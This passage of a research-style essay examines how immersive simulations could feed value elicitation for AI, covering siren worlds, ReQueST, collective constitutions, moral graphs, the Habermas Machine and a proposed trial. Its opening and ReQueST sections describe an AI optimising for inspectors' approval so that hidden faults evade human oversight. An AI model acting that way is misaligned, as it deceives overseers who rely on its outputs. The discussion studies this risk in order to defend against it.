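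If siren worlds are possible, a sufficiently wide search for whatever inspectors rate highest could find one by accident, even without a malicious AI. Armstrong also described marketing worlds, which rank highest purely because they appeal to inspectors and need not conceal anything terrible. People in a truly good world would have little reason to keep demonstrating their happiness in case someone was watching, so the citizen's neighbour, who is on hand to explain how content he is, would fit better in a marketing world.

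A simple model shows how much selection matters. Suppose that there are 1,000 scenarios, whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A panel rates each one:

rating = true value + error

The errors also follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent of the true values. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so the best-rated scenario scores about 4.6. True values account for half of the variance in the ratings, so the scenario's true value is on average half of its score, or about 2.3.

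If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the ratings have a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16, and the winner scores about 10.3. But only a tenth of the variance in the ratings comes from true value, so the winner's true value is about 1.0.

| Scenarios searched | Standard deviation of error | Rating of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
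| 1,000 | 3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

With the larger errors, the panel is more than twice as enthusiastic about a future that is less than half as good. Immersion could reduce the errors by helping people notice things they care about, such as how lonely a street feels. It could also increase them, if the weather and the music affected ratings more than the way people in the scenario live. Researchers could not tell from the ratings alone which had happened, because larger errors produce high scores.

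Asking a second panel to rate the winner would help if the two panels made independent errors. If those errors had a standard deviation of 1, the second panel would give the winner about 2.3 on average, and the drop from 4.6 would show that the first rating was exaggerated. But if both panels rate the winner too highly because they enjoy the same sunset, the second rating will also be about 4.6. Simulations are especially prone to such shared errors because everyone sees the same scenes. A larger panel averages out individual quirks but not errors that all its members share.

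In this model, searching more widely always helps on average, because even a badly judged winner is better than a scenario chosen at random. To produce siren worlds, the model would also need a few rare scenarios with enormous errors. Suppose one scenario in 100,000 has a true value of −10 but gets a rating of 8. A search of 1,000 scenarios has about a 1% chance of including one. A search of a million will almost certainly include several, and one of them will almost certainly win, because the best ordinary scenario is rated only about 6.9. The wider search therefore lowers the expected value from about 2.2 to close to −10.

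Armstrong's remedy is to search less hard. The panel could accept the first scenario that seems good enough, say with a rating above 2. When the errors have a standard deviation of 1, about 8% of scenarios pass, and those that do are worth about 1.3 on average. That is well below 2.3, but the chance of accepting a siren world is only about 1 in 7,900, however many scenarios the AI could have generated.

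He also suggests considering only the futures that would follow from a limited set of real decisions. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million futures, which he thinks is few enough to make a siren world unlikely. Whether he is right depends on how rare siren worlds are. If one future in 100,000 were a siren world, there would be more than 300 of them. His argument also assumes that none of the decisions involves an AI that is trying to win the inspectors' approval.

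### Scenarios chosen to expose mistakes

An AI can also select scenarios to find out where it has misunderstood people. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early algorithm for this called ReQueST. It first learns how an environment works, then generates imaginary sequences of events for a user to label as good, neutral or unsafe. It uses the labels to train a reward model, which predicts how the user would judge other events. An agent starts acting on those predictions only after this training.

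The algorithm looks for four kinds of imaginary sequence: those that several copies of the reward model rate differently, those unlike anything the user has labelled, those the reward model rates very low, and those it rates very high. The low-rated sequences are used to check that the model has learned what is unsafe. The high-rated ones are included because some of their ratings will be mistakes that an agent could exploit.

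Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem to illustrate the benefit of unusual scenarios. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible and someone who refuses to divert a trolley towards anybody will agree in most situations, such as when the side track is empty. No number of these ordinary cases will reveal which kind of person the user is, but a single unusual case with several people on the main track and one on the side track will. This argument for simulating strange futures conflicts with Rahwan and colleagues' advice to stay close to the present.

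ReQueST has an explicit setting for this conflict. It chooses the sequence that maximises

usefulness + λ × log(probability)

Here usefulness measures how well the sequence serves one of the four purposes, and probability is how likely the sequence is in the learned model of the environment. A high λ keeps sequences realistic, while a λ of zero removes this pressure. In a simple navigation task, the algorithm needed unrealistic sequences to learn about a trap it would otherwise never have come across, though Reddy and colleagues had designed the task to produce that result. In a car racing game, realistic sequences worked best. The comparison still shows that the right amount of realism depends on how different the future will be from the present, which nobody knows for transformative AI.

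In the navigation task, the algorithm learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. Agents trained by the standard methods failed 75% of the time. However, the users were simulated by programs that always gave the correct label and, unlike people, could not get tired, feel ill in a headset or be charmed.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) extended the method to three-dimensional environments and feedback from real people. This approach reduced unsafe behaviour to about a tenth of what reinforcement learning usually requires. The researchers did not have to define safe behaviour, but they had to assume that people can recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe situations.

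ReQueST shows people the cases its reward model rates highest, using much the same search that could turn up a siren world, and relies on them to notice what is wrong. That reliance is reasonable when the case is an agent about to drive off a road, but much less so when it is a whole society. The citizen would notice a frightened child or an empty shop, but probably not that a pension fund will run out in 30 years or that the AI drafts every law the parliament passes. If an AI kept revising the scenario to improve her rating, it would tend to remove only the faults she can see.

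Researchers could measure how serious this is by planting faults in a scenario and counting how many of them people find. Suppose people who read a plain description find six out of ten, while people who spend two hours in the headset find three and like the society more. The headset would then have made people worse at finding faults, even if it helped them understand what an afternoon there felt like.

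## How could immersion be built into value elicitation for AI?

A simulated society is useful to an AI developer only once someone turns people's reactions to it into guidance for a model. Researchers already have several methods for doing this with written answers. Each method could incorporate a simulation, though at a different step and with different risks.

### Voting on principles

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants wrote 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything that training could not achieve.

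Software then sorted the voters into two groups whose members tended to vote alike, and scored each statement:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to pass. If two-thirds of voters are in group A, and 95% of A and 60% of B agree with a statement, then 83% of all voters agree with it, but it scores only 0.57 and fails. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is partly right, because a view that few people in either group share has no chance of passing, but either group can also block a principle that most voters support.

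The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The first model showed less social bias than the second and did about as well on language and mathematics tests.

A simulation would fit best just before the vote. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports that one of the public's statements was "The AI should not give advice". Voters might reconsider that statement after five minutes simulating a parent whose child has a fever at two in the morning and whose chatbot refuses to help. They would also need to meet someone who had followed confident but wrong advice, or the simulation would just be an argument for giving advice.

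Immersion could contribute more to deciding which principle should give way when two conflict, a question the vote left open. The researchers added each principle separately and left such conflicts to the model. A scene can make participants choose. For example, a manager might ask an AI assistant why an employee keeps missing meetings, when the assistant has been told that the employee is ill and wants to keep it private. Participants could say whether helpfulness or privacy should give way, and why.

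Better answers from participants may still have little effect on the model. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet studied how closely a model follows specific principles in its constitution.

Developers have also changed how they use public input. OpenAI compared the results of its 2025 survey with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they did not. Anthropic has moved away from short rules. Sibarium (2026) reports in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* that the company now trains Claude on an 84-page constitution meant to instil good judgement. A one-line principle that won a vote has no obvious place in such a document. Anthropic might learn more from an account of what people chose when two principles conflicted, and why.

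### Mapping which values people find wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues think one-line principles are too vague to guide a model. They propose a moral graph instead, a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a particular situation.

Five hundred Americans each picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what a chatbot should pay attention to when answering. If participants began with a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the slogan protected, or about a time when they had lived by that value. It summarised each participant's answers on a values card, which might include an instruction to look for people in the girl's life whose experience could give her perspective.

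Each participant then read three stories, also written by GPT-4, in which someone moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that situation. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages. It passes support along the arrows, so if people think B is wiser than A, and D is wiser than B, D gains from both judgements. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89% felt well represented.

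Nobody can tell an interviewer about a time they lived by their values in a society without paid work. A simulated day in such a society would give citizens something to describe. For example, if a citizen left a simulated boat shed early to collect a child, the chatbot interviewing her could ask what she noticed just before she decided to go.

However, values from a simulation may be less reliable. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a rousing speech can't easily give people a false value, because only someone who regularly acts on a value knows what to pay attention to when acting on it. Two hours in a headset can't create that familiarity, and participants can only notice what the designer included.

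The stories are already small simulations, and they are one-sided, because the researchers had GPT-4 make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that the method is susceptible to the model's biases. An immersive version might be more persuasive. Before building one, researchers should write each story in both directions, from value A to value B and from B to A, and show each participant one of them at random. If most people in both groups approve of the change they read about, the storytelling is producing their approval.

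Participants can also write the ending of a story themselves. Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, describe an unfinished story about parents ordering a robot nanny. It stops as they start to choose the robot's personality and appearance, and the participant writes the rest. The citizen's day could likewise stop at noon, and she could plan the afternoon. The designer would still control the setting, but the researcher would learn what she wanted to do there, as well as whether she liked what somebody else had planned.

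An AI could also try to infer people's values from how they behave. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with a bot for a month, and an AI then predicted their answers to a standard values questionnaire. It overestimated how much they cared about self-direction and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. Even so, 13 of the 20 ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values. A system that inferred values from people's movements in a headset could make similar mistakes, and their confidence in it would be a poor check on its accuracy.

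### Drafting a statement together

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, looks for statements that a whole group can accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on British residents, mostly in groups of about five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

Each person first wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as ballots in an election and gave the group the leading statements. Members ranked these, criticised the winner in writing and then ranked revised versions.

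Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Group members also agreed more about the issue afterwards, which did not happen when people exchanged views directly.

A follow-up by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, treats gathering opinions as a separate task. A simulation at that stage could give people more to write about. But if all five members of a group had met the same contented neighbour, they might agree only because they had seen the same scenes. Organisers could instead group people who saw a favourable version with people who saw an unfavourable one. A statement that both sides accept is less likely to depend on the designer's choices.

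Agreement may also be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus.

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, aimed instead to help people accept decisions they disagree with. In their experiment, 181 people voted on work policies, such as a higher minimum wage, and then saw decisions that went against their votes. Some could first explore other participants' views and hear them describe their experiences, and this group trusted the process more and considered it more legitimate. Recordings like these are vivid and cheap, and they are true, unlike a scripted neighbour's account, but the speakers can describe only the present.

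*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different problem, people's limited time to read, write and return to a discussion, by having AI representatives deliberate for them. A simulation takes more of people's time, and a representative that knows only a citizen's past opinions may not predict how a simulated day would change those opinions. It may be better for people to spend their time on the simulation and leave more of the drafting to the AI.

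### A trial of the citizen's question

Researchers should test whether simulations improve answers before adding them to any of these methods. They could start with the citizen's question of whether AI should take over most paid work if every adult receives a comfortable income.

The researchers would write one list of facts about the imagined society, including the income, who owns the machines and how often payments arrive late. They would then write two half-hour accounts of a day there. In the favourable one, a neighbour enjoys repairing boats and his payment arrives on time. In the unfavourable one, he has found nothing he wants to do and his payment is late. Both accounts would include every fact on the list, so neither would be false.

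Each of the two accounts would be made into a first-person story, a video and a virtual reality scene, which makes six groups. A seventh group would read only the original paragraph, because it is closest to what surveys use now. Everyone would briefly try a headset before random assignment, for the reason shown in the yogurt experiment.

Participants would answer the same questions before the experience, just after it and six weeks later:

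- Should AI take over most paid work on these terms?
- If life were certain to be as described, how good would it be for you, from 0 to 10?
- How likely is it that this policy would produce such a life?
- How often do payments arrive late, and who owns the machines?

The second question is about values, the third calls for a forecast, and the last tests whether people learned the facts. Some people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, so a random fifth of each group should skip the first round of questions.

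After the second round of answers, half the participants would discuss the question in groups of five that mix formats and versions. The other half would think about it alone for the same length of time. Everyone would then answer again. The main comparison between formats would use the answers given before the discussion, so that one talkative group member could not affect the result.

The trial also needs a question with a checkable answer. Researchers could recruit some people who are about to retire, ask them to predict how satisfied they will be three months into retirement, and then ask them at three months how satisfied they are. Retirement differs from a whole society without paid work, but it does remove paid work from someone's life while they still have an income.

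Virtual reality would count as an improvement if people who used it made more accurate predictions than people who read the story or watched the video, and if the designer's choice of version influenced them no more than it influenced the other groups. A change in support in either direction, such as a rise from 50% to 60%, would not count as an improvement.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
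| Video and virtual reality improve predictions equally | Use video, which is cheaper |
| The two versions pull answers further apart in virtual reality | The headset gives the designer more influence |
| Support rises, but only the forecasts have changed | People are more optimistic, and their values are probably the same |
| The formats differ on the day but not six weeks later | The effect was temporary |
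| The versions differ before the discussion but not after it | Discussion may correct the slant, so organisers should include it |

### How many people would it take?

Suppose 50% of one group says yes and the researchers want to be able to detect 60% in another. They usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of people needed in each group is then:

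n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. The first term is 7.84, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, and the squared difference is 0.01. The result is 384.2, so each group needs 385 people.

Seven groups would need 2,695 people. If a fifth of them failed to answer six weeks later, the researchers would have to recruit 482 per group, or 3,374 in total.

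Most virtual reality research is far smaller. The experiments on moral dilemmas that Pucci and Gagliardi list each had between 15 and 293 participants. If an experiment had two groups of 30 people, the share choosing an option would have to differ by about 32 percentage points, such as 50% against 82%, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so small experiments can miss changes large enough to decide a referendum.

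Some of the trial's questions, such as whether the headset gives the designer more influence, require even more people. Answering that one means comparing the gap between the two versions in virtual reality with the gap in text. Detecting a 10-point difference between those gaps takes about 785 people in each of the four groups. With 385 in each, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points.

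Discussion also reduces how much information each person adds, because people who have talked to one another tend to give similar answers. If the correlation within groups of five is 0.1, researchers need 1 + (4 × 0.1) = 1.4 times as many people for the same precision, or 539 instead of 385. Adjusting for answers people gave before the experience reduces the number needed, by roughly half if those answers correlate at 0.7 with the later ones.

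The headset sessions would be manageable, since ten headsets and six sessions a day would cover 770 people in 13 working days. Building two convincing versions of a society would probably cost much more than running the sessions. For comparison, Fulay and colleagues note that citizens' assemblies often have only 100 to 200 members and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

If the trial went well, a consultation could have a panel of 100 people spend time in the simulation and write statements about what mattered to them there. Thousands of others could then vote on the statements online, without a headset. For example, the panel might notice that nobody in the simulated town seemed to be in charge, and turn this into a statement that anyone can understand. The panel's reasons would have to make sense to voters who had not been in the simulation.

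### When the two answers disagree

Suppose 100 people answer yes or no before and after the simulation:

| | Yes afterwards | No afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes before** | 40 | 7 |
| **No before** | 18 | 35 |

Support rises from 47% to 58%, so the majority changes sides. The simplest response is to publish the whole table, with both figures. This is honest, and it lets readers see that 75 people did not change their answers, which they could not tell from the two percentages alone. But a developer still has to choose a default behaviour for its model.

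If the two answers are combined, with weight w on the later one and 1 − w on the earlier one, support is 47 + 11w per cent. This passes 50% once w is above about 0.27, so the choice of weight can decide which side wins. Researchers should therefore set the weight before they see any answers. Any weight would be arbitrary without evidence to support it, which the trial could provide. For example, if virtual reality had made predictions more accurate, researchers could give the later answer more weight.

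The third option is to take the conflict back to the 25 people who changed their minds, explain how the designer staged the day, and ask what they think now. Depending on their answers, final support could be from 40% to 65%. Asking them respects participants more than applying a formula would, and their reasons may be more useful than the final count. But it takes more time, and some people will still be undecided.

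The moral graph suggests how to use those reasons. Klingefjord and colleagues found that many conflicts disappear when people say which situation each value applies to, or find a third value that balances the other two. The citizen may have said no because she wants to be needed and yes because she wants time with her family. She might then accept a society in which people can work less without losing their place in a team. If she finds no balance, the researchers can leave the conflict unresolved, as Klingefjord and colleagues did in about 4% of cases. A model that learned from her answers could then explain both considerations to a user who asked about automation, without recommending either side.

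A developer could also adopt only principles that pass the vote both before and after the simulation. This rule is cautious, but it means the simulation can only remove principles. If people needed the experience to see why a principle mattered, that principle would fail the first vote.

### Who can take part?

Any method that requires a headset excludes some people. Simulator sickness is the best-documented reason, but blind people and many people with epilepsy would also need an alternative. *Collective Constitutional AI* left out people unfamiliar with generative AI because they had trouble with the task in pilots, and requiring a headset would narrow such a sample further.

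Participants could choose their own format if a trial had first shown that the formats produce similar answers. Otherwise, it would be hard to tell whether answers differed because of the participants or because of the formats they chose.

Some alternatives need very little equipment. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, argue that people find it hard to express in text the values they act on but don't put into words. In workshops, 12 researchers used diaries, images and interface elements such as sliders to describe where AI had gone wrong in their own work and how they wanted to correct it. The study was too small to show that this gives better answers than a survey, but the diaries recorded real events.

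Museums are another possible place to reach people. The Centre for Sociodigital Futures' *Tomorrow is within us* records a February 2026 symposium in Bristol for museum directors, artists and researchers who create public experiences of the future. One museum in Adelaide has explored job interviews by lifelike AI characters. The Museum of Tomorrow in Rio de Janeiro has had more than 8 million visitors since 2015, many of whom had rarely or never been to a museum before. Museum visitors are not a random sample of the public, but a museum could recruit one.

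The participants at Bristol recommended simple, low-tech forms of immersion and more use of sound. In one session, they sat in a darkened room while an artist's voice guided them through an imagined planet. Their report contains no evidence that this improves anyone's answers, but an audio version would be cheap to add to the trial.

### What may organisers put people through?

Simulating an unfavourable future could distress participants. Someone who has just lost her job to an AI system might find a simulated day without work painful, but excluding her would leave out a person with a great deal at stake.

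The philosophers Ramirez and LaBarge propose an equivalence principle, under which if it would be wrong to put someone through an experience in reality, it is also wrong to put them through a virtually real version of it. An experience is virtually real when people respond to it as if it were really happening. Researchers value simulations because they produce this response, but the more strongly a simulation does so, the less researchers can excuse the distress it causes with the usual defence that none of it was real.

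One objection is that much of the harm in real events comes from their consequences, and a simulated eviction leaves nobody homeless. The principle can allow for this because it concerns what the person experiences, not what she loses. The terror she feels is real even if it lasts ten minutes and leads to nothing.

A principle that ruled out every simulation of something that would be wrong to do for real would be too strict. Trainee pilots practise engine failures in simulators, although no instructor could ethically cause one on a passenger flight. The trainees know what to expect, and the practice may save lives. It seems more reasonable to require a stronger justification the more real and distressing a scene is likely to feel, and to treat consent as only part of that justification. A frightening scene would be harder to justify in a consultation than in a flight school, especially if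 a video would teach people the same thing.

The principle could also bias the results. If organisers are allowed to show people a happy afternoon but not a frightening one, immersive consultations will favour whichever policy has the more pleasant scenes. Organisers can reduce this bias by applying the same limit to the good and bad versions. The bad version might show a late payment and a dull afternoon, while a narrator describes the worst outcomes in the same words to every group. Organisers would then have to narrate the good version's most joyful moments too, rather than show them.

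Organisers should tell people in advance what kinds of scene to expect, let them stop at any time without losing their payment, and contact them a few days later. They should also keep the answers of people who stop early, because if someone can't bear to stay in a simulated future, that is evidence of how they feel about it.

The Bristol report also raises concerns about who controls these visions of the future and whether immersive technology makes people feel they are losing control. It warns that experiences tend to be one-off and that public events can create false hope of change. The trial's later questions would partly address the problem of one-off experiences, and an independent organiser might help with the concerns about control. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly on AI independent of both governments and the leading AI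 developers.

False hope is harder to avoid, because a convincing simulation can make participants feel they are helping to build the future they see. Before the simulation starts, the organisers should say who will receive the answers, which decisions are still open and when participants will hear the outcome.
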